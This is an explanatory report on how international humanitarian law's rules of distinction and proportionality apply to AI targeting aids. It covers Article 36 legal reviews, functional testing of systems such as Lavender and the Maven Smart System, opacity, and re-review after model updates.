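# What evidence could show that an AI targeting aid respects distinction and proportionality

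## What is an AI targeting aid, and what do distinction and proportionality demand?

An AI targeting aid is a computer system that helps people find, identify, rank or assess targets in war, while a person decides whether to attack. Most of the literature calls it an AI decision-support system. Armed forces want these aids because their drones, satellites and intercept stations collect far more data than analysts can review, and because they want to strike faster. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, limits what they may strike. Its rule of distinction lets attackers aim only at combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Its rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage.

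A manufacturer or defence ministry may want to claim that its aid respects both rules. That claim can mean at least three things, and each needs separate evidence.

### From intelligence to strike

Armed forces plan attacks in a repeating cycle. Military doctrines divide this cycle differently, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several of them into four phases: commanders set goals, staff identify targets and choose the means to attack them, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess the results. In practice, staff move back and forth between the phases and run some of them at the same time.

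*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the American cycle for planned air strikes, which takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the day's missions. Staff nominate and rank targets, match targets to weapons and weapons to aircraft and crews, and then write the orders. They have done much of the early work in spreadsheets and slides that different headquarters struggled to keep consistent, and mismatched versions can get civilians or friendly troops killed. The process that an AI aid speeds up therefore already had errors, which matters when comparing targeting with and without the aid.

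Suppose the candidate target is a warehouse at the edge of a town. An aid might find it by flagging, from hours of drone video, that trucks keep arriving there at night. It might then classify the warehouse by matching what the sensors show to a type of object that the force already treats as a lawful target, such as an armed group's ammunition stores. An aid might also locate the target, which means finding the coordinates of a building or, for a person, can mean tracking a phone to an address. Another tool may rank the warehouse against several hundred other candidates, and another may forecast how many people in the nearby houses a strike would kill or injure (a collateral damage estimate). An aid can also propose a weapon. A commander then approves, changes or rejects the proposal, and after a strike an aid may help to assess the damage.

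People still seem to handle one step in this chain, deciding whether a class of persons or objects, such as the active members of armed group X, is a lawful target. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls this step legal qualification and finds few signs that states intend to use AI for it. States use the aid for the sorting that follows, which requires further choices about the sorting method and the features that count as signs of membership. A mistake at any of these points can kill civilians. The lawyers may qualify the wrong class, the chosen features may be ones that civilians share, the classifier may malfunction, or the force may name the right target but strike someone else.

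A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform only has to decide whether that person is a combatant. When an aid puts a name on a list today for an attack next week, it must classify the person correctly, and someone must then identify and locate that same person correctly. If 95 of 100 names on the list are right, and a tracking tool finds the right person 95 times in 100, only about 90 strikes in 100 will fall on someone who belonged on the list, assuming that the two kinds of error are independent. The second kind of error can also happen without AI. In Wolf's older example, NATO aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because the planners had mistaken it for a different building, not because anyone had concluded that an embassy was a lawful target.

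### Kinds of aid

Software for these tasks is decades old. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, using a formula that always returns the same answer for the same input. Newer aids instead learn statistical patterns from data. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort them by whether they describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action, and note that one system may do all three. For questions of evidence, it is more useful to sort them by how they are built.

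An image classifier attaches a label such as "truck" or "artillery piece" to part of a picture or video. Project Maven, the best-known American programme, began in 2017 by using classifiers to review drone footage, which by 2019 ran to more than four million hours. The task is narrow and the set of labels is fixed, so a tester who knows what was in the picture can mark each answer right or wrong.

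A data-fusion system combines sensor reports, imagery, intelligence, the positions of friendly units, and sometimes social media into one picture of the battlefield. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco take the Maven Smart System as their main example. It gathers data, generates suggestions, lets users build their own displays, shares the picture between units, and connects to existing weapons-control software. Once a human approves, it automatically passes target details and fire orders to the artillery. An error can start in any of the feeds or in the way the system combines them. For example, if the system links a correct photograph to the wrong address, it produces a wrong target even though no classifier has failed.

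General-purpose models, mostly large language models, are trained for open-ended use and then adapted or prompted for a particular job. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American company that advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on material including military doctrine and IHL, to help users choose a munition to destroy a target. The same model could summarise an intelligence report and draft a target nomination. Its answers are free text, and nobody can list in advance every question users will ask. These categories mix in the field, since a fusion system may take input from image classifiers and use a language model as its front end.

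None of these is an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. If an autonomous weapon wrongly marks a person or object as a lawful target (a false positive), it attacks unless something stops the attack. A false positive from an aid leads to harm only if a human believes the output and acts on it.

Whether a system is an aid or an autonomous weapon depends on its settings as much as its hardware. Blanchard and Bruun point to the American Patriot air-defence system, which has a manual mode, where the operator decides to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages by itself. They also warn that an aid effectively becomes an autonomous weapon if its operators passively approve whatever it recommends. For similar reasons, Nadibaidze and colleagues distrust the word "support", which implies that the system helps.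 Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, go further and argue that aids are already part of the core work of identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can displace people from legally significant decisions. If they are right, the human decision that defines an aid has to be shown for each system and cannot be assumed from its label.

### The rules and their wording

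The standard statement of the rules is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but both accept distinction and proportionality as customary law. These are the provisions that matter most for targeting:

| Article | What it requires |
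|---|---|
| 48 | The parties must always distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. |
| 50(1) | If there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as one. |
| 51(4) | No indiscriminate attacks: attacks that nobody directs at a specific military objective, or that use means which cannot be so directed or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. |
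| 51(5)(b) | An attack is also indiscriminate if the civilian harm to expect from it would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". |
| 52(2) | An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. |
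| 52(3) | If there is doubt whether a normally civilian object, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, is serving military action, attackers must presume that it is not. |
| 57 | Those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify the target, choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and refrain from disproportionate attacks. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. |

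Under Article 52(2), whether an object is a military objective depends on the circumstances at the time as well as on what kind of object it is. A bridge qualifies while an army is moving supplies over it and may stop qualifying when the front moves away, though it looks the same from the air. A person's protection can also change, since under Article 51(3) civilians lose it only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A classifier can therefore correctly identify a truck or a person without establishing whether either is a lawful target.

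The presumptions in Articles 50(1) and 52(3) are hard to apply to any aid that outputs a score. The Protocol contains no figure for how much uncertainty counts as doubt, so if a system rates a man as 80 per cent likely to be a fighter, somebody in the armed force has to set a threshold or leave it to each officer. Schools are among the Protocol's examples of objects presumed to be civilian in case of doubt. Woodcock and Dorsey's *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) begins with the American bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed at least 157 people.

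In the proportionality rule, "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged by the harm and advantage its planners had reason to foresee, so the death toll alone cannot prove or disprove a violation. "Concrete and direct" rules out vague hopes of advantage, such as a general weakening of the enemy's will. "Excessive" has no numerical threshold. It compares civilian lives and homes with military gain, and there is no common unit for the two. Ten expected deaths might be excessive in an attack on a lone sentry but not in an attack on a headquarters.

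The duty to take precautions covers only feasible ones. Wolf gives the usual definition of "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Algeria, in a declaration that WIPO reproduces, ties the word to the circumstances, information and means available at the time. In Wolf's interpretation, a precaution is feasible if the civilian lives it would save outweigh the military disadvantage, which may include delay. For instance, if reviewers spend more time on each proposed target, the same staff will review fewer targets.

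Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) leaves little room for that argument, because it holds that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot then plead lack of time. The two positions are compatible when the enemy sets the pace, for example when rockets are about to be launched, but they conflict in the usual case, where the attacker bought the aid in order to go faster.

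Lawyers judge all of this by whether a reasonable commander, acting in good faith on the information reasonably available at the time, could have made the same decision. Wilful ignorance is no defence, though. Wolf quotes the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor, which said that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. An AI targeting aid is now part of such a system, so whether it was reasonable to rely on its output must depend partly on what the commander knew, or should have found out, about how often the aid is wrong. Test results therefore carry legal weight, although they cannot settle whether a particular attack was lawful.

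### What it could mean for an aid to respect the rules

Taken literally, an AI targeting aid can neither comply with distinction and proportionality nor violate them. The precautions in Article 57(2)(a) bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and software does neither in the legal sense. Article 49 defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, and a list of proposed targets is not an act of violence. Blanchard and Bruun give the settled view that humans make the legal determinations and cannot transfer them to a machine, and that aids only inform those determinations. The lawfulness of each attack also depends on its own circumstances.

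Article 51(4) of the Protocol prohibits attacks that employ a means of combat that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. The prohibition applies to the attack, even though the reason for it is the nature of the means. A state's legal review of new weapons under Article 36 also rests on the idea that some means are unacceptable in themselves. If an aid's outputs were little better than chance, it would be unlawful to attack on the strength of those outputs alone, and the people who did so would still be responsible for the breach.

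So the statement that an aid respects the two rules has to be shorthand for another claim, which may be an accuracy claim that the aid's outputs are correct often enough. To support it, testers run the aid on many cases for which they have ground truth, the best available answer to what each person or object really was, and count the mistakes, especially false positives. The cases have to resemble the places, data and settings in which the force will use the aid. Testers can compare forecasts of civilian harm with what investigators later found on the ground, but they have no ground truth for what counts as "excessive". Someone also has to decide how often the outputs must be correct. As Wolf observes, a stricter standard keeps more civilians off the list but misses more real targets, and the Protocol does not set the acceptable trade-off.

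The claim that an aid respects distinction and proportionality may instead mean that its users remain able to apply the law. Testing this requires watching typical staff use the aid under realistic time pressure, with wrong outputs mixed in with right ones, to see how many wrong ones they catch. Testers would also check whether users can find out where an output came from and how old its data is, and would compare them with similar staff who work without the aid. Human Rights Watch argues that aids can degrade the judgement on which compliance depends. Dorsey (2025) argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* that relying too much on computed figures can crowd out the contextual judgement needed for a lawful proportionality decision. Greater accuracy may even make this problem worse, since people who have seen a system be right two hundred times in a row have little reason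 to check its next output.

The speaker may instead mean that the attacks made with the aid are lawful. To check this, an investigator needs the file on each attack: what the planners knew about the target and the people around it, which further checks were feasible, what military advantage they expected, and who approved the strike and why. The death toll alone isn't enough, because a strike may have been lawful even though it killed civilians whom no feasible check would have revealed, or unlawful because nobody verified the target, even if no civilians died. These files don't exist until the aid is used in war, and afterwards the armed force whose conduct is in question usually holds them.

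## Must a targeting aid pass an Article 36 review, and what can the review conclude?

The files on attacks come too late to inform the decision whether to field an aid. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires an earlier check. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers disagree about whether a targeting aid needs such a review. Even a thorough review leaves much for a commander to decide about a particular strike.

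### Who has to hold reviews

The idea of reviewing new weapons goes back to 1868, when the states that signed the St Petersburg Declaration renounced small exploding projectiles and agreed to revisit the subject as science improved their weapons. No other treaty took up the idea until Additional Protocol I in 1977. By then Sweden and the United States had been running formal reviews for three years, according to the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006). The guide describes the method that most reviewers accept.

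Article 36 binds more than 170 states, and most of them probably do not comply. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to hold reviews. When the ICRC compiled its guide, six states had shown it their review instructions: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. France and the United Kingdom said they held reviews but did not release the rules for them. For the Asia-Pacific, the ICRC's *Australia*, a report on a seminar for governments, names only Australia and New Zealand. Other states may hold reviews without disclosing them, but if one of the remaining 150 or so parties buys a targeting aid, outsiders have no grounds to assume that a lawyer reviewed it first.

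Buchan counts the United States and Israel among the states that review weapons, although the Protocol does not bind them. The US Defense Department has held its reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, today under Directive 5000.01 (Wood and Hamilton 2026, *Winning by the Rules*). A separate directive, 3000.09, adds a senior-level policy review for autonomous weapons. The US government denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, so on its own view it could narrow the reviews without breaking an international obligation. Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that Article 36 does not bind it, but called legal reviews "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare.

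Several lawyers think neither state is as free as this suggests. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point to a broader requirement to ensure that weapons are used lawfully. The ICRC reasons in its guide that a state barred from using illegal weapons must find out whether its new ones are illegal. Buchan reaches a similar conclusion from Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for IHL, but warns that this duty is narrower than the Article 36 duty. Common Article 1 requires a check against IHL before fielding, whereas Article 36 applies from the first study and covers every rule of international law that binds the state.

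### A weapon, a means or a method?

Article 36 applies to a targeting aid only if the aid is a weapon, means or method of warfare, and the Protocol doesn't define these terms. A weapon is commonly understood as an instrument for carrying out attacks. A list of proposed targets is not an attack, so a targeting aid on its own is hard to call a weapon.

A targeting aid is more likely to count as a "means" of warfare than as a weapon. Older commentaries treated the two terms as near synonyms. In 2003 Justin McClelland, an officer who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces, defined means separately as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force", such as a mine-clearance vehicle. A method is the way a force uses its weapons and means, at the level of high-altitude bombing rather than the tactics of one platoon.

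Buchan applies McClelland's definition to three Israeli systems from the war in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, the Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Human operators make the final decision in each case, but Buchan counts all three systems as means of warfare because they help operators identify enemy forces and structures and so directly affect what Israel can attack. He cites a 2023 article by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders in support, and borrows a test from researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, under which a surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information used in targeting. Software that maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate does not meet this test. The boundary is not always clear, however, since a terrain map that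 shows which track the trucks can use may lead analysts to the warehouse.

Klonowska (2022) proposes reviewing "technologies of warfare" instead of arguing over the word "weapon". She offers four criteria: whether using the item could breach international law, whether it is integral to critical military decisions, whether it provides information that people can act on, and whether the state intends it for the conduct of hostilities. The third criterion separates a camera feed, which only displays a scene, from target-recognition software, which interprets it. The first is the weakest because applying it means partly deciding in advance what the review is supposed to find out.

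Klonowska's precedent is cyber operations, where many states now review tools that do harm only through a chain of effects. A targeting aid also contributes to harm through a chain, but the comparison is imperfect because one of the links is a person who can say no. Klonowska replies that an aid can become integral to the decision, even when it never acts alone, if people lose their skills or trust the machine too much. Buchan reads her longer study, *Article 36* (2022), as implying that aids can be means of warfare but resting its conclusion on the safer claim that they are at least methods.

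Governments have committed themselves to less. In a 2017 joint paper quoted by Buchan, the Netherlands and Switzerland accepted that a targeting sensor acquired as a critical component of a missile system belongs in the review of that missile. They said it was "up for debate" what else, apart from weapons, counts as a means of warfare. Under their approach, an aid built into a missile system would therefore get a review, but one that runs on a laptop at headquarters might not.

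The American definitions are narrower still. US policy requires reviews of weapons and weapon systems but not of means of warfare in general. In a footnote to its guide, the ICRC reproduces the definitions that a Defense Department working group had proposed by 2001. These start with the components a weapon needs to operate and emerging technologies with legal implications, but then limit weapon systems to components "having direct injury or damaging effect on people or property". A 1979 army regulation contains nearly the same limit. Software that proposes targets does not directly injure people or damage property, so under this wording it could enter service without a law-of-war review, even though the missile it helps to aim would have had one. The definitions are old, and an American service may have its lawyers review such software anyway, but the wording would not require it. Australia's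 2005 instruction, by contrast, expressly listed "targeting devices" among weapons.

One way to avoid the American limit is to treat the aid and the weapon as a single system. Buchan does this for Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, because it goes from identifying an incoming missile to firing at it without interruption. By that reasoning, the human approval that makes something an aid also separates it from the weapon system. The Maven Smart System is a borderline case because it sends fire orders to the artillery automatically once a human approves the target.

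Buchan has the better reading of the treaty. It refers to a "weapon, means or method", and the word "means" would add nothing if it covered only weapons. His reading also fits the article's purpose, which is to identify unlawful tools before they are used in battle. But it rests mostly on scholars' views and one officer's definition. Little state practice supports it, which is a weakness in an argument about what states have agreed to.

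General-purpose models raise a further difficulty because there may be no obvious moment to hold the review. A ministry might buy a language model for office work, and a year later a targeting cell might begin drafting nominations with it. Buchan holds that a state must review surveillance software developed for the police as soon as the state settles on a military application for it, and the same rule should cover the language model. However, reviews normally start when a procurement office sends the lawyers a file, and here nobody has procured anything new. The ICRC advises officials who are unsure whether something is a weapon to ask the reviewing authority, but this works only if somebody in the targeting cell thinks to ask.

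### How a review proceeds

No treaty prescribes a procedure for the review. A standing committee or a single official with expert advisers may carry it out. In principle, even a commander in the field could do it with a legal adviser, though Buchan doubts that anyone there would have the technical knowledge to assess an AI system. In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force condenses the usual practice into four steps, which form the core of the guide Australia revised in 2024.

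Reviewers first decide whether the item falls within their state's definition of a weapon, means or method of warfare. They then look for a rule that specifically bans or restricts it. The ICRC's list of such rules includes the treaties on poison, gas, expanding bullets, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. None of these deals with software that proposes targets, so a targeting aid will normally pass this step.

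In the third step, reviewers apply the general prohibitions of international law, which forbid weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, weapons that can be expected to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A targeting aid is software and does not itself wound anyone, so the last prohibition matters most. In the fourth step, the state may add its own limits as a matter of policy. The ICRC also wants reviewers to consider the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience", phrases from the Martens clause. Buchan thinks the clause only helps to interpret other rules and cannot by itself make a weapon unlawful.

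Article 36 covers all of international law, so reviewers must also consider human rights. The right to privacy hardly matters for a rifle, but a targeting aid may depend on intercepted calls and location records from a whole city. An aid that does well on distinction could therefore still fail the review because of how it gets its data. States in the European human rights system would have to ask whether the European Court of Human Rights' eight-part test for mass surveillance applies to wartime operations abroad, which is unsettled.

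The ICRC tells reviewers to start with a full technical description and the types of target the designers had in mind. They should then examine the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including its failure rates. They should also have the power to demand more information and order tests. A review is therefore a legal judgement about evidence that engineers and testers produce, and legal reasoning cannot make up for poor tests.

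Reviewers judge all this for the item's "normal or expected use". They need not foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. This sensible limit is hard to apply to targeting aids. Suppose the manual tells officers to check each proposal against two other sources, but the unit receives so many that officers will approve most within a minute. The reviewer may ignore hasty approval if it counts as misuse, but has to assess the aid on that basis if the unit's workload makes it predictable and therefore the expected use. The second reading fits the ICRC's guide better, because the guide ties a weapon's legality to how the force is expected to use it on the battlefield as well as to its design. A reviewer who follows the guide would need to know how many targets are planned per day and how many officers will check them, and a technical description of the software includes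 neither number.

The reviewer can approve the item, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. Buchan quotes Australia's wording for conditional approval: use is "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations".

### Why a review cannot clear an attack in advance

A reviewer can find that something is indiscriminate by nature without knowing about any particular attack. The ICRC's older commentary on the Protocol gives the example of a weapon so imprecise that it would inevitably cause indiscriminate damage. Such a defect is present wherever the weapon is used, and test data can reveal it. A reviewer could therefore refuse a targeting aid whose proposals were hardly better than chance everywhere the force meant to use it.

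Proportionality is different because the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage both depend on the particular attack. Suppose the aid correctly identifies a warehouse as an ammunition store and correctly estimates that a strike at noon would kill about ten people in the houses nearby. The day before an offensive, destroying the ammunition might save a brigade. A month later, with the armed group in retreat, the same ten deaths might well be excessive. The reviewer, who may have approved the software two years earlier, knew neither the expected deaths nor the expected advantage.

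Much of distinction also depends on circumstances. Buchan takes an example from the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, in which a soldier fires into dense woodland after hearing a rustle. The attack is probably indiscriminate if the soldier has no other information, but probably not if intelligence reports had warned of an enemy attack from that wood. The rifle is the same in both cases, so inspecting it could not show whether the attack was indiscriminate.

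As Copeland explains in the Lieber Institute series, traditional reviews do not cover the targeting rules. They assess whether a weapon can be used lawfully, and commanders are responsible for how it is actually used. The University of Queensland's *Holding autonomy to account* (2021) likewise treats a review as certifying only that a state can field a system consistently with IHL. Passing a review is therefore evidence only that the aid has some lawful use.

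Reviewers can still identify features that make lawful attacks harder. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which a force could hardly use against a target in a crowded area without breaking the rules. A targeting aid might have a comparable flaw if its harm forecast counted registered residents but missed the displaced families sheltering with them. The reviewer could conclude that officers should not rely on the forecast in towns full of displaced people, though not which strikes would be disproportionate.

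### Conditions for commanders to apply

Buchan bases his account of AI reviews on this last possibility. He describes the review as a two-way process in which the reviewer tells commanders how they may lawfully use a system and attaches conditions, which the force then writes into its rules of engagement or operating procedures. His main example is an uncrewed vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that selects and engages targets by itself. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only in the conditions where it is accurate.

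The example is persuasive because the conditions he chose are few and easy to check. An officer can look at the sky, the ground and the speed setting before sending out the vehicle, and testers can vary each of them on a range. For many targeting aids, the conditions that reduce accuracy are harder to see. A system that flags people partly by their phone contacts may do worse where relatives share handsets or where aid workers call everyone in the district. An officer looking at a name and a score cannot tell whether either is happening. A condition that forbids using the aid "where civilian behaviour resembles that of fighters" would be correct, but no one at headquarters could apply it.

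Buchan also applies the approach to a real aid, Where's Daddy?. Striking people at home creates a clear risk of civilian deaths, and a clear risk of excessive ones if the targets are junior fighters. He would have the reviewer warn commanders of these risks, require a careful collateral damage estimate before each attack, and remind commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a less destructive munition. These conditions are sound, but they largely restate Article 57, which already requires commanders to assess the expected harm and choose means that reduce it. A reviewer would add more by forbidding the tool's use against junior fighters, or by requiring someone to confirm, within the hour before a strike, who is in the building.

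When technical experts cannot show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, Buchan proposes stricter limits, such as defensive use only, stable and predictable environments only, or direct human control at all times. Requiring human control does little for a targeting aid, because a person already makes the decision by definition. To make a difference, the requirement would have to specify what that person must check and how much time they have to check it.

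Limits on the type of target are more promising. Reviewers can already permit an incendiary weapon against structures and vehicles with nobody in them while forbidding its use against people. They could likewise approve an image classifier for proposing radars, missiles and warships, but not people or houses. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 and since reissued, gives a reason for such a limit. Radars and warships are military objectives by nature, so their legal status tends to stay the same, while a house's status depends on its use. An officer can see which kind of target is on the screen, and an auditor can later check whether the unit respected the limit.

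### Reviewing one function at a time

Copeland's proposal in the Lieber Institute series examines the software in more detail. He adds a "functional review" to the traditional steps. Australia put this review into the new third part of its guide and planned to try it out over one to two years from early 2024. For each function that the targeting rules regulate, the reviewer identifies the rule and the standard that the system must meet, and describes the settings in which the system will perform that function. The reviewer then considers the performance data, analyses the legal risk in each setting, and decides how much human control the function needs and who is responsible for it. Testers run the system through realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. These tests may show that the system performs a function lawfully in one setting but not in another.

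Copeland wrote this for autonomous weapons, but it suits targeting aids fairly well because it starts with what the software does rather than whether it is physically destructive. For the warehouse and a search for a named person, it might produce the following questions.

| Function of the aid | Rule at stake | A question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies the warehouse as an ammunition store | Verifying that the target is a military objective, Article 57(2)(a)(i) | How often does it mark ordinary storehouses in comparable towns? |
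| Tracks a named person to an address | The same duty to verify | How often is it the wrong person, or an old address? |
| Ranks the warehouse among other targets | Choosing the target that endangers civilians least where the advantage is similar, Article 57(3) | Does the ranking take danger to civilians into account at all? |
| Proposes a munition | Choosing means that minimise civilian harm, Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | Does it offer a less destructive option when one would do? |
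| Forecasts deaths in nearby houses | Refraining from disproportionate attacks, Article 57(2)(a)(iii) | Where do its forecasts tend to be too low? |

Each of these questions is more useful than asking whether "the system" complies with IHL. A reviewer could approve the munition tool, restrict the classifier to open country and reject the tracker. This method also suits general-purpose models better than a single verdict would, because the reviewer can approve a model for summarising reports but not for naming people. The force then has to stop users from asking it for names, which is difficult when the interface is a text box.

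The method still needs a standard for passing, which IHL does not provide. The University of Queensland article says that states must create their own compliance standards for each function, and that these would be stricter in a crowded city than in an empty desert. It does not settle whether a machine should match human performance or exceed it. A state that sets its own standard, tests its own system and judges the results can reach almost any conclusion. Because errors accumulate from one function to the next, reviewers have to assess the whole chain as well as its parts.

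### Systems that nobody can explain

Many AI systems are opaque, meaning that even their developers cannot fully explain why a given input led to a given output. The ICRC argues that if users cannot understand, predict or explain what an autonomous weapon will do, they cannot direct it at a specific military objective, and using it is "tantamount to blind firing". Such a weapon would be indiscriminate by nature, and reviewers would have to reject it for every purpose.

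Buchan shares the worry but does not think the reviewer should refuse approval automatically. He accepts that good test results without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement", and puts the burden on the technical experts to satisfy the reviewer. If they fail, the reviewer first tries to set strict conditions, and refuses approval only if those prove impossible or inadequate.

The disagreement is partly about whether reviewers can rely on statistics without understanding how a system works. Weapons reviewers have long accepted some statistics, since the ICRC's own guide asks for failure rates. If three shells in a hundred fail to explode, a commander can plan for that without knowing which three. The same argument could be made for an opaque classifier with a well-measured error rate. The ICRC resists it at least for complex swarms of weapons, where it doubts that a commander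 could reasonably anticipate effects known only as probabilities. Its doubt is reasonable for learned systems more generally, because an error rate is informative only while conditions resemble the test. Without some grasp of what a classifier responds to, nobody can tell which changes in the surroundings matter.

The ICRC's paper expressly excludes decision-support systems, and its argument depends on the weapon striking without a further human decision, which is not true of targeting aids. An officer who receives an unexplained tip from an aid can send a drone to look at the warehouse. Armies have always used informants whose reasons they could not inspect, and they did so lawfully when they checked what they heard. But the argument applies in full when the officer has no independent way to check. If a system gives a man a score of 80 per cent based on a thousand weak signals, and there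 is no other evidence about him, then approving the strike means relying on the score alone. A reviewer who takes the ICRC's reasoning seriously should therefore ask both whether an aid is opaque and whether its users will have other evidence about the targets it proposes.

### When an updated model counts as new

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, means and methods, and AI systems change far more often than rifles do. Wood and Hamilton note that deployed models benefit from retraining on current data from the theatre of war, but that testing one version can take longer than it takes the supplier to produce the next.

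These sources agree that some changes call for another review. The ICRC says reviews should cover modifications that alter a weapon's function, and existing weapons whose legality may be affected when the state joins a new treaty. It also recommends a new review whenever new evidence about performance or effects emerges, even after purchase. The Australian Department of Defence's internal rules require a legal review of anything "new or materially modified" before it enters service. Buchan also adopts a test of material change, under which a state needs a new review if it modifies software that passively defends its own networks so that the software pursues attackers into theirs, but not if it makes a drone lighter to save fuel.

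They disagree about review between such changes. Copeland, in the Lieber Institute series, wants the review to cover the system's whole life, from early advice to designers, through a formal decision before first use, to monitoring in service. Australia's 2024 guide adopts this approach for autonomous weapons. Buchan thinks Article 36 doesn't require continuous review, and names Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders among those who would go further.

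A retrained classifier shows the difficulty with Buchan's test. Its function is the same, since it does the same job through the same screen, but it may make different mistakes. It might now recognise a new type of rocket launcher but also start marking farm trailers. Wood and Hamilton warn that small changes to a dataset or training process can shift a large model's behaviour significantly and in ways that are hard to trace. A lawyer could see from a description that the change to a lighter drone was harmless, but nobody can know whether retraining made a material change until someone has tested the new version.

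The ICRC's formula for autonomous weapons fits this case better, because it requires a new review if machine learning changes how the system functions in a way that affects how it selects or engages targets. For a targeting aid, the need for a new review would then depend on whether its proposals change. The two camps could agree in practice if the first review stated which tests every update must pass and how far the error rates may move. An update within those limits would go into service, and any other would return for legal review. This would satisfy Buchan's test without a full legal review every week, but the reviewer would have to commit to specific figures for the limits.

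General-purpose models can also change without retraining. A unit may rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to a new archive of intercepts. The supplier may replace the model behind an unchanged product name. British policy, as Buchan quotes it, commits the ministry to a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. That would cover all of these changes, but the ministry can review only those it learns about.

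Wood and Hamilton suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, so that review runs alongside development and keeps pace with it. Problems found early are cheaper to fix. But under their plan the companies decide whether to take the advice, and an adviser who helped to shape a product is in a poor position to reject it. The ICRC wants a reviewing body that can work impartially. Embedded advisers could prepare the evidence for such a body but should not replace it.

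### Sellers' assurances and secret files

A state that buys a targeting aid cannot rely on the seller's word that it is lawful, or on another state's review. The ICRC says this explicitly and advises buyers to obtain all the relevant data before they sign. The British government follows the same rule and reviews equipment that allied forces already use. McClelland warned that sellers may make "impressive assertions" about accuracy, effects and even legality. A buyer also needs its own review because it may combine the product with weapons or tactics that the seller never considered, or may have joined treaties that the seller's own government has not.

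The rule is hard to meet when the product is a general-purpose model. The buyer needs to know how often the model errs on the buyer's own intelligence reports, in the languages of the war it expects to fight. A developer that built the model for the general public may not have measured this. If not, the buyer must test the model itself or restrict it to tasks for which the buyer has evidence.

Outsiders usually cannot learn what a review concluded, because states tend to conduct reviews in secret and classify the results. Buchan accepts national security as a legitimate reason for this, but adds that secrecy leads to uneven rigour and to doubts about whether some reviews take place at all. States have become a little more open about procedure. Australia has published its guide, France has proposed that governments exchange information on how they conduct reviews, and under Article 84 a party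 to the Protocol may ask another about its procedure. None of this discloses the result for a particular system. When a ministry announces that an aid has passed legal review, a member of parliament or a journalist cannot tell whether the reviewer approved it for every purpose or only for proposing artillery pieces in open country, with a second source to confirm each one.

After an alleged violation, an international fact-finding commission under Article 90 could ask to see the review, but states have rarely even considered using one, according to the University of Queensland article. Secrecy can also cause problems inside the armed force. At an expert meeting in 2023, several participants stressed that users and their legal advisers must know the conditions for which a reviewer approved a system. If the classified file never reaches them, they have no way to make sure the system is used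 only in those conditions.

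## How could distinction be measured, and how many trials would be enough?

A reviewer can limit an aid to the settings where it is accurate only if somebody has measured its accuracy. Wolf counts that measurement as a precaution in its own right, because a force cannot judge which further precautions are worth the military disadvantage until it knows how often its software marks civilians as targets. A slower method that halves the errors would spare many civilians if two proposals in ten are wrong, but few if one in a hundred is, and then the delay might outweigh the benefit.

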